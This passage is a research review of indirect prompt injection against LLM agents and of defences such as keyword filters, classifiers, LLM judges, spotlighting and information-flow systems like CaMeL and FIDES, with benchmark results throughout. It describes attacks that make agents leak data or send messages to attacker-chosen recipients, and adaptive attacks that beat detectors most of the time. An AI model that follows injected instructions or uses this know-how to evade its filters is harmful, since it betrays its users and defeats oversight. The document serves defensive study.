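Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Server*, counted 12,230 tools across 1,360 MCP servers, or about nine per server. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company OX examined 15,465 publicly indexed servers and found no vetting by the marketplaces that list them. The two surveys probably drew on different lists, so the difference between their server counts does not measure growth. Neither count shows how many servers have been attacked.

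The most careful measurement of injection attempts covers public web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and checked the matches, partly by hand, to exclude tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages per million addresses. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387.

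Only 13 of the 15,387 tried to extract data: nine asked for the model's standing instructions and four for other secrets. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage. Thousands more came from site owners trying to keep AI systems from reusing their content or to detect automated visitors. Much of what this method counts as prompt injection is therefore closer to deterring AI systems than to stealing data.

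Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models obeyed such text, in 5,200 trials with 13 models. Compliance was highest, at up to 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. The trials only asked models to summarise pages, so they provide little evidence of how an agent that can open private files and send messages would behave.

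The count is a lower bound, as the researchers say in a passage quoted in trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026). A phrase search misses disguised text, other languages and the plausible requests that OpenAI considers most effective. Common Crawl also holds few pages that require a login and no private email or chat messages, the entry points for EchoLeak and the second WhatsApp demonstration. However, about half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical information sent along with a page, and an agent that receives only the page's text would not see these.

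Google's researchers repeated a similar search over several months. They searched 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, focusing on static sites such as blogs and forums and excluding social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what they found looked like pranks or experiments by individual site authors, according to Google, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*.

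The security company Check Point recorded a steeper rise, according to SmarterArticles. Its detections of indirect injection grew roughly fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed. This share cannot be compared with the crawl results because it is based on prompts rather than web pages. More sensitive detection or a change in whose prompts Check Point observed could account for part of the increase.

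## Filtering tool outputs before the next step reads them

An organisation can vet every server it connects and still receive malicious text through a legitimate one, as happened in the GitHub demonstration. The NSA therefore recommends checking tool outputs as well as the tools themselves, and treating each output as "untrusted input to the next phase of the pipeline".

### The NSA's list of checks

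The NSA begins with four general checks: content length, disallowed keywords, rate limits and application-specific policies. It gives no thresholds or examples, so developers have to define each check for their own tools.

A length check accepts or rejects an output based on its length. If a price tool normally returns about 200 characters, a host could reasonably reject a result of 20,000. The check is less useful for web pages, whose length varies widely, and a hostile instruction can fit in one sentence. A rate limit caps the number of calls or outputs over a period. It can slow an attacker who needs many attempts, but it doesn't check content, and a single message could leak the contract in the running example.

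Application policy is the broadest item. One rule might require every result from the price tool to contain a number and a currency, which an output schema can enforce. Another might forbid the assistant from taking a message recipient from a web page. To enforce that rule, the host needs labels that record the source of each piece of data.

The NSA also recommends looking for injected instructions and "toolchain pivot attempts". It doesn't define the second term, which presumably means text that steers an agent from one tool to another. In pipelines with several components, the NSA advises organisations to log and inspect each MCP tool's output before passing it to the next tool.

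A company could run these inspections in a proxy between the host and its servers. The NSA warns that security proxies that understand MCP are still limited and early in development, so it urges caution, especially with sensitive data. In the running example, such a proxy would read the confidential contract.

Output inspection also misses some of what the model reads. In the first WhatsApp demonstration, the hostile text was in a tool's description and never appeared in an output.

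### Keyword lists

A keyword scanner checks text against a list of phrases or patterns and returns any matches. It is ordinary code that uses little computing power and always returns the same result for the same text, and an investigator can see which rule caused a block. The NSA includes keyword scanning in its list, but David C of the NCSC tells developers to be wary of "deny-listing" (blocking text that contains known bad phrases) because attackers can rephrase an instruction in infinitely many ways.

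The two positions are compatible. The NSA lists keyword scanning as one check among several and doesn't claim that it stops injection, while David C argues that a determined attacker can get around it. A keyword list should catch attacks that someone copied with little change, and Khodayari and colleagues found thousands of these on public web pages by searching for phrases. But a scanner on a live agent would also block the kinds of harmless tutorials and news articles that they had to exclude. For an agent that can reach private data, David C's warning should carry more weight, because valuable data gives an attacker a reason to reword the attack.

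### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers commonly test more sophisticated filters on AgentDojo, a benchmark from Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It simulates four settings: an office suite (email, calendar and cloud storage), the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The agent has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and some need as many as 18 tool calls.

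The benchmark also has 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. Each case places the hostile text somewhere the agent will read during its task, such as in an email. Ordinary code then examines the simulated accounts to determine whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use an LLM to score the results because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the scorer too.

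AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

In 2024, no model completed more than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and adding a separate attack detector cut the rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection worked.

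The 8% figure came from a generic attack that did not account for the detector. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is extremely easy to build a defence against any one specific attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Many later researchers still tested their defences only on the attacks that came with it.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is usually a small language model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each tool output, and the host blocks any output that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text.

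*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026), *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) all compare their own defences with classifiers based on DeBERTa, a small language model, on AgentDojo tasks. Each cell in the table gives the result without the classifier, then the result with it.

| Test | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
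|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b | 62% → 39% | 26% → 4% |
| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-32b | 84% → 37% | 30% → 6% |
| Lin and colleagues, Qwen3-max | 80% → 44% | 39% → 8% |
| Lin and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% → 35% | 17% → 1% |
| Ying and colleagues | 85% → 40% | 45% → 4% |

The classifiers stopped most of these attacks, but completion of harmless tasks fell by 37% to 56%, a drop few companies would accept.

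Part of the drop in task completion comes from how the host handles an alarm. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, a detection ended the whole run, so each tool output in a task was another chance for a false alarm to end it. If every task involved five outputs, false alarms on about 14% of outputs would be enough to reduce completion from 85% to 40%. A filter that removed only the suspicious sentence would do less damage. Wang and colleagues found that only 6 of the 41 defences they surveyed work at the level of a passage or smaller.

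The other drawback of filtering is harder to remove, because harmless outputs often contain instructions too. For example, a colleague's email asking the user to forward a file looks much like an attack. *ActGuard* (2026) reports that the classifiers it tested either missed attacks or filtered out material the agent needed. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports that filtering lowered attack success but made agents unreliable.

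### How small error rates add up

Even a much better filter would have trouble with long chains of tool calls. Suppose a filter misses 5% of hostile outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, and its errors are independent. The probability that it misses at least one of 20 hostile outputs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The probability that it raises at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%, for 50 harmless outputs, and about 87% for 200.

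Most of the alarms would also be false. If one output in 10,000 is hostile, a million outputs include 100 hostile ones. The filter flags 95 of them, along with 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless outputs. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real. A person reviewing them would dismiss more than a hundred false alarms for every real one and would probably stop reading carefully. For half the alarms to be real, the filter would have to flag no more than about one in 10,500 harmless outputs.

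This result depends heavily on how common attacks are, which nobody has measured for tool outputs. If they were about as common as on public web pages, where Khodayari and colleagues found about eight injected pages per million addresses, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. If the rate were 1%, close to the share that Check Point observed among prompts, about half of the alarms would be real.

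The independence assumption is also too simple. False alarms tend to cluster, since a filter that wrongly flags a supplier's page today will probably flag it again tomorrow. Misses cluster too, which is worse because an attacker who finds one wording that passes can reuse it, and the 64% figure is then too low.

### A second model as judge

A developer can ask another LLM to judge each tool output instead of training a classifier. The developer gives this LLM the output and asks whether it contains instructions that the agent shouldn't follow. The LLM returns a verdict, sometimes with an explanation or a cleaned copy of the text.

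Ying and colleagues provide a good argument for using a separate judge. They found that models could often recognise an injection when asked about it directly, but still acted on it when they came across it during a task. A separate judge only has to decide whether an output contains an injection. However, it adds a model call for every output, and an injection can mislead it too, because it reads the hostile text.

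AgentVisor, the system that Ying and colleagues built, reduces that second risk by keeping raw tool outputs away from the judge. The judge reads the developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool call that the agent proposes and a short record of earlier steps. It then checks three things:

1. whether the tool suits the agent's role
2. whether the call serves the user's goal
3. whether its arguments match the people and items that the user named

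If the office assistant tried to send the contract to a stranger, the call should fail the third check. The judge would then explain the problem to the agent, which gets one chance to revise its call.

In the AgentVisor tests, attacks succeeded 0.65% of the time on average, and task completion was only 1.45% lower than with no defence. These results are much better than the classifiers', but two details of the design are worrying. The record of earlier steps includes short summaries of what tools returned, so some outside text may still reach the judge. The program also runs the revised call without checking it again. Ying and colleagues tested only hand-written attacks, which might not exploit either weakness.

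### Marking external text

A developer can also leave the text in place and make its origin more obvious to the model. Microsoft researchers proposed several ways of doing so, which they call spotlighting. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts special markers before and after the external text.
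- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all its words.
- **Encoding** converts the whole text into a code such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

In each version, the developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model not to follow anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a particular keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, it followed the instruction more than half the time. Delimiting roughly halved that rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding badly hurt GPT-3.5 Turbo's performance, though GPT-4 mostly maintained its performance. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiting because better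 versions of spotlighting were available and an attacker who learned the markers could defeat it.

Some later comparisons used delimiting anyway. In tests by Lin and colleagues with Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 39% of the time without it and 40% with it. Yu and colleagues measured a drop in attack success from 26% to 23% with gpt-oss-120b. These results support the advice against delimiting but provide little evidence about the other two versions.

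Google's researchers tested a form of spotlighting that inserts a marker every eight characters. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it worked mainly by disrupting how the model splits the attacker's words into tokens, and it would probably work poorly in some languages. Microsoft's more encouraging explanation was that marking shows the model where the text came from. If Google is right, the technique garbles the attack without telling the model anything about its source. That would fit the finding by Ye and colleagues that models judge where text comes from by how it sounds. David C says only that marking can make an injection harder.

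### Attackers who adapt

All the attack figures so far come from fixed attacks, written without knowledge of the defence. Such figures can understate how often attacks would succeed against that defence if they were designed to defeat it. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported using AgentDojo to test an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*). The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tried them on the rest, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

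CAISI also repeated attacks on five goals 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. The odds must therefore have varied greatly between goals, which a single average doesn't show. The tested model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest.

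The most thorough test of published defences followed in October 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited content from a model. The defences relied on prompting, special training, filtering or information hidden from the attacker.

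For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attacks they thought most likely to beat it. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed a text, scored the result and used the score to improve the next version. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the 12 defences, although the originally reported rates were near zero for the majority.

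| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marking | Above 95% |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Google's proprietary detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |

AgentDojo's own attacks had succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1% of the time. Many of the texts that got past the detectors contained nothing obviously harmful, and a detector strict enough to flag them would also have flagged a lot of ordinary text.

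These rates are for a very strong attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and their search against the detectors received the verdict and confidence score after every attempt. Someone who plants text on a web page usually gets much less feedback. Nasr and colleagues also caution that rates for different defences aren't necessarily comparable. The study is strong evidence that these filters can't guarantee safety, but it doesn't measure how often they would fail in everyday use.

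Combining detectors did not solve the problem either. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their errors were independent, and the errors are not independent when an attacker keeps revising a text until it gets past both filters. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful because they are easy to deploy and stop unsophisticated attacks.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a weaker and more realistic attacker, who doesn't know which defence is in place and learns only whether an attempt succeeded. PIGuard had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded, well below the 71% that Nasr and colleagues recorded. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but keeping a filter's scores hidden from outsiders seems sensible.

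Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action. If the user says "do whatever this email asks," a filter has almost no basis for rejecting instructions in the email, since following them is the task. The office assistant is easier to protect because its user has specified both the action and the recipient.

Five of the ten defences in the AutoDojo study kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o mini. Adaptive attacks got past four of those five. The exception was Progent, which limits the tool calls an agent may make and doesn't need to recognise hostile text.

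Newer models still need such limits. In a public competition, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models, and they succeeded at least once against each model. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the less resistant ones too.

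David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may reveal its early stages. Blocked outputs could reveal them too, so they are worth logging even when the filter is easy to bypass.

### Rewriting outputs

Some 2026 filters rewrite every output, so they don't have to decide which ones are hostile. VIGIL, from Lin and colleagues, combines rewriting with a check on the agent's actions. One LLM first derives a set of limits from the user's request alone. Another component restates tool descriptions and outputs as neutral facts, removing commands and false urgency. The agent then considers several courses of action, and another LLM checks them against the limits and the request before the agent carries one out.

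Lin and colleagues tested VIGIL on 949 cases adapted from AgentDojo, in which the hostile text is in ordinary content such as emails. They added 959 cases in which the hostile text comes from the tools themselves, in their descriptions, results or error messages. The first number in each cell is again the result without the defence.

| Measure | Qwen3-max | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless tasks completed | 80% → 74% | 65% → 41% |
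| Attack success, ordinary content | 38.9% → 0.3% | 16.7% → 0.2% |
| Attack success, text from tools | 73.8% → 8.1% | 58.9% → 12.0% |
| User's task completed, text from tools | 16.0% → 27.5% | 12.9% → 18.5% |

With Qwen3-max, VIGIL greatly improved security with little loss of ordinary usefulness. Lin and colleagues call the loss with Gemini 2.5 Pro moderate, but the agent completed over a third fewer tasks than it did without VIGIL. Even with VIGIL, most users attacked through their tools would not have got their task done.

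Lin and colleagues also tested VIGIL on Qwen3-max with one part removed at a time. Attacks through ordinary content succeeded 12.3% of the time without rewriting and 7.0% of the time without the action check. For attacks through tools, the action check mattered more than rewriting. The success rate rose to 45% without the check and to 24% without rewriting. Filtering text alone would therefore have left much of the risk. The attacks were again fixed, and both the rewriter and the checker are LLMs that an adaptive attacker could target.

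### Reducing free text to typed fields

Yu and colleagues go further and discard most of what a tool returns. Before a call, their system prompts the model to specify the expected data, its format and plausible values. After the call, an LLM extracts only the data that fits this specification. From the supplier's page, only the price data would reach the agent.

This resembles an output schema, except that the model writes a new specification for each call and an LLM checks the output. It can handle tools whose developers never wrote a schema, but it lacks the certainty of a check in ordinary code.

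Some tasks need long passages of text, such as an email to summarise. For these, a second component shows the text to an LLM and checks whether the text triggers a tool call. If it does, the LLM removes the passages that triggered the call.

With both components, average attack success stayed below 0.4% on all three models that Yu and colleagues tested, but the agents completed far fewer harmless tasks. With Qwen3-32b, completion fell from 84% to between 37% and 45%, depending on the order of the components. Extraction alone was a better trade-off, leaving completion at 64% and reducing average attack success from 10.3% to 0.8%. The second component often mistook normal data for an attack and deleted information that the agent needed.

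Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't catch a false value in the right format. If an assistant looks up a colleague's address to send contract details, a hostile tool output can supply someone else's, which is still a valid email address. The assistant then calls the tool its user wanted but sends the details to the wrong person. To catch the substitution, the host would need to track whether the address came from the user's own contacts or from a stranger's text.

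## Tracking where data came from and blocking unsafe flows

Several research systems track where each piece of data came from, so they don't have to recognise hostile text. They let an agent read such text but prevent the text from determining what the agent does or where data goes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states a strict version of this principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

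The underlying technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. The host attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels when the agent combines data, and checks them at each sink (a tool or argument through which data takes effect or leaves).

### Labels and the check at a sink

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use labels that combine a trust level with a set of permitted readers. When an agent derives something from two pieces of data, x and y, the result takes the lower trust level and keeps only the readers who may see both:

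trust(x, y) = min(trust(x), trust(y))

readers(x, y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Alice asks an assistant to summarise a public web page about salaries together with her company's payroll file.

| Data | Trust | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Payroll file | Trusted | Alice and HR |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Alice and HR |

The summary is untrusted even if the model ignored the page when writing it. This rule is cautious because a host can't determine exactly which inputs influenced a model's output.

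Before the assistant sends a message, the host can make two checks:

- Reader check: recipients ⊆ readers(message)
- Trust check: trust(decision to send) = trust(recipient's address) = trusted

The reader check passes if everyone who will receive the message is allowed to read it. If Alice asks the assistant to send the summary to an outside accountant, the check fails because the accountant is neither Alice nor a member of HR. The trust check passes if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send or the choice of recipient. The next table assumes the assistant had already decided to send the message when it read the page.

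| Message | Recipient | Source of the address | Reader check | Trust check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | HR colleague | Alice | Pass | Pass |
| Summary | Outside accountant | Alice | Fail | Pass |
| Summary | Outsider | Web page | Fail | Fail |
| Summary | HR colleague | Web page | Pass | Fail |
| Copy of the page | Outsider | Web page | Pass | Fail |

If the recipient's address came from the web page, the message fails the trust check no matter who the recipient is. The reader check stops the payroll data from reaching an outsider, but it would let the assistant send a copy of the public page to an address the attacker chose. That would leak nothing private, but the attacker would still have made Alice's account send a message.

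A host that requires both checks sends only the message in the first row. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows an outbound message that passes either check. Under this rule, the accountant gets the summary, on the assumption that Alice meant to release it. This is more convenient but relies on Alice knowing what the summary contains. The rule would also allow the HR message with an address from the page.

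### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Once an ordinary agent reads one web page, its whole context becomes untrusted, along with every later decision. When Costa and colleagues added label checks to an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, its completion rate on AgentDojo's Slack tasks fell from 93% to 20%, even without any attacks.

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never receives outside text. That text is processed by a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's results are stored in named variables, so the privileged model can have "email summary 1" shown to the user without receiving its contents. Ordinary code replaces the variable name with the actual text.

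This protects the choice of actions but not the values they use. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that Google DeepMind's researchers found in the design. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send a document to Bob, whose address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the document goes to the attacker even though the privileged model's plan is correct.

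### CaMeL step by step

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which adds labels to the two-model design. For the office assistant's task of comparing a supplier's prices with a confidential contract, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the page, opens the contract, compares the prices and messages the colleague.
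2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The planning model never sees what the tools return.
3. When the program needs the price from the page, the interpreter gives the page to the quarantined model, which must return a value in a specified form, such as a number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Values derived from it inherit the tags.
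5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function that examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and then allows or denies the call.

Hostile instructions on the supplier's page could make the quarantined model return a false price. They could not add a tool call, because the program already exists, or change the recipient, because the user named that person. A policy could also check that the colleague is allowed to read the contract. The task can therefore go ahead, whereas the privilege-dropping rule that David C endorsed would block it.

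If an address comes from outside text, the policy can allow known contacts and ask the user about anyone else. Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The company that runs the planning model never receives the tool outputs, so a smaller model on the user's own machine could handle the private data.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time while the program runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. It converts the program into a finite set of states and tests whether any path through them breaks a rule, such as one requiring approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path does, the system describes it to the planning model, which can revise the program. The method assumes a loop can run any number of times, so it may reject some safe programs.

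*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test of CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but without attacks CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 user tasks, compared with 59 for the SecureClaw system. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL's code and were comparing it with their own product, so CaMeL might do better if its own developers ran the test.

According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), TypeGuard, a system similar to CaMeL, has this loss too. It completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its flow policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's developers observed that many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit".

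### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a more flexible system called FIDES. Its planning model still chooses one tool call at a time and can react to results. FIDES hides part of a tool's output only if showing it would make the context less trusted. For example, the planning model might see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

The planning model can pass a hidden value to another tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model extract information from it. It can also read the value directly, but this makes its context untrusted, and the policy may then block later calls.

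The design also lets a label record how much information a value can carry. Suppose the user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. To choose the next call, the planning model can ask the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about the emails and read only the answer. A policy can accept this because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. The quarantined model then extracts the meeting details, which go to the calendar tool without the planning model reading them. An attacker could still add a fake meeting to the calendar, but could not make the assistant do anything else.

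In the AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted values without checking labels reduced the number to 21. Those attacks still succeeded because the planning model sometimes opened a hostile value and followed the instructions in it. With label checks, no attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues corrected these counts by hand, since AgentDojo had counted some harmless or blocked actions as successes.

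The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody was attacking.

| AgentDojo setting | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average of the four | 84% | 42% | 50% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES beats an ordinary agent with the same checks by 8 percentage points. A company considering FIDES would probably care more about the 34 points FIDES loses against an agent with no checks. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points because o1 handled hidden variables better. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably lose less. But a better model can't recover tasks that the policy is meant to block, such as reading a file and making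 the payments requested in it.

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, argue that the comparison with an undefended agent is unfair. In practice, they say, such an agent asks a person to approve every consequential action, while an agent with label checks needs to ask only when a check fails. They therefore counted the tasks that agents running on o3-mini completed without approvals. The undefended agent completed 24% and FIDES 50%. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59%, because its planning model has access to the labels and policies and can plan around them.

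PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document, which changes the document's label to trusted. For an emailed list of ten chores, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. That single decision is riskier than each separate approval, because any injection the user overlooks in the email becomes trusted text.

The argument is convincing for companies whose staff review each action. It is weaker for users who have set their agents to allow everything, as Invariant Labs found many do, because label checks would interrupt them more than they are interrupted now.

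### Patterns for narrower agents

A company that doesn't need a general-purpose assistant can get similar protection from a simpler design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues at Google, IBM, ETH Zurich and elsewhere describe six design patterns. The first five separate outside text from the agent's choice of actions.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through tool outputs |
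| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside text | Change what the calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Give a false answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model reads outside text and stores its results in variables | Change the stored values |
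| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The host removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the tool call, but not the wording of the reply |

One of the paper's examples is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounting department. If a single model reads every file, instructions in one hostile file could make it send the others to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A hostile file can then at most get itself included in the email, which the attacker could also achieve with a fake invoice.

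Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs instead. They applied the patterns to ten cases, including a customer service chatbot and a résumé screener. Only the dual LLM pattern suited the software engineering agent, the most open-ended of the ten.

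### Agents that remember: SPA

Most of these designs deal with one request at a time, but many agents keep information for later requests. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details. The invoice contains an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay Monday's invoice. If the agent no longer has a record of where the account number came from, it uses untrusted data in the payment.

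SPA stores each result with its label. When the user makes a new request, the planning model sees descriptions of the stored results but not their contents. It writes one complete plan before any tool runs, using only six kinds of step. Ordinary code then calculates the label of every value in the plan and applies the same rule to every tool:

secrecy(data) ≤ secrecy level the tool may receive

trust(data) ≥ trust level the tool requires

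If a step fails, SPA rejects the whole plan and doesn't let the planning model try again, because Girrens and Wang don't want the model to keep revising an unsafe plan until the checker accepts it. CaMeLoT allows revisions, but no tool has run at that point, so the feedback contains no outside text from the current task. This reduces the risk, though repeated attempts would still make a gap in the policy easier to find.

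The plan checker also tracks information that leaks through decisions. For example, an agent might send a reminder to an outsider only if a confidential salary exceeds some amount. The reminder contains nothing secret, but its arrival reveals that the salary is above that amount. FIDES doesn't prevent this leak, because Costa and colleagues judged that blocking it would restrict agents too much. SPA gives every step that runs under a condition the label of the data the condition depends on, so it would reject the reminder.

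Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model. They also split each of the 97 tasks into two to five successive requests to test stored results. Each table cell gives the result without label checks, then with them.

| Test | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 53% → 29% | 0.4% → 0% |
| Successive requests | 63% → 35% | 0.3% → 0.2% |

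For single requests, the label checks stopped four successful attacks out of 949 and reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. They stopped so few because the test attack mainly tries to insert new instructions, which fixing the plan in advance already defeats. Label checks matter more against false values, such as the attacker's bank account number. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the test hardly covers delayed attacks through memory, so the value of the checks against them is still unknown.

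SPA makes the agent much less useful partly because it applies one trust requirement to all of a tool's arguments, so a single untrusted argument is enough to reject the call. If the office assistant's messaging tool required trusted data, SPA would reject the price comparison because the price came from the supplier's page. FIDES can require a trusted recipient and still allow an untrusted message, which suits that task better. Girrens and Wang suggest separate requirements for each argument as future work.

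Storing labels seems to reduce performance less than enforcing them does. When a later request needed a result that an earlier one had stored, its plan retrieved that result 90% of the time with label checks and 95% without.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Writing the plan first works well when the user's request determines the steps, but badly when the agent has to discover them. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and more than 40% of its banking and Slack tasks as depending on what the agent reads. Label checks also reduce the ordinary agent's performance the most in banking and Slack. As Wang and colleagues point out, the prompt in most benchmark tasks already specifies everything the agent must do, which favors designs that plan first.

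*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan along the way and sometimes follow helpful instructions from a third party. According to Ma and colleagues, CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model tested. No attacks succeeded either, but that means little because the agent completed no tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen have a similar difficulty, because a planning model that can't see the screen must prepare for everything that might appear. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that plans from one version of CaMeL adapted for this work averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. Plans for AgentDojo averaged about 5 calls and 4 branches.

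*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a compromise called SARA, which lets the agent read everything and plan as it goes. Before the agent makes a tool call with real effects, SARA checks whether the user's request supports that call. Outside text may fill in details of the task but may not extend it. If the user asks the agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can supply the file's identifier but can't add a second recipient.

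Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in SARA's four main tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Unlike a system that compares labels, SARA has to interpret the request and the outside text, and it can get this wrong. It may suit open-ended work better than label comparison, but it can't offer the same guarantee.

### Wrong labels and missing policies

Information-flow control guarantees only that the agent obeys the labels and policies it is given. If someone mistakenly marks a company's payroll file as readable by everyone, the reader check will let the agent send it anywhere.

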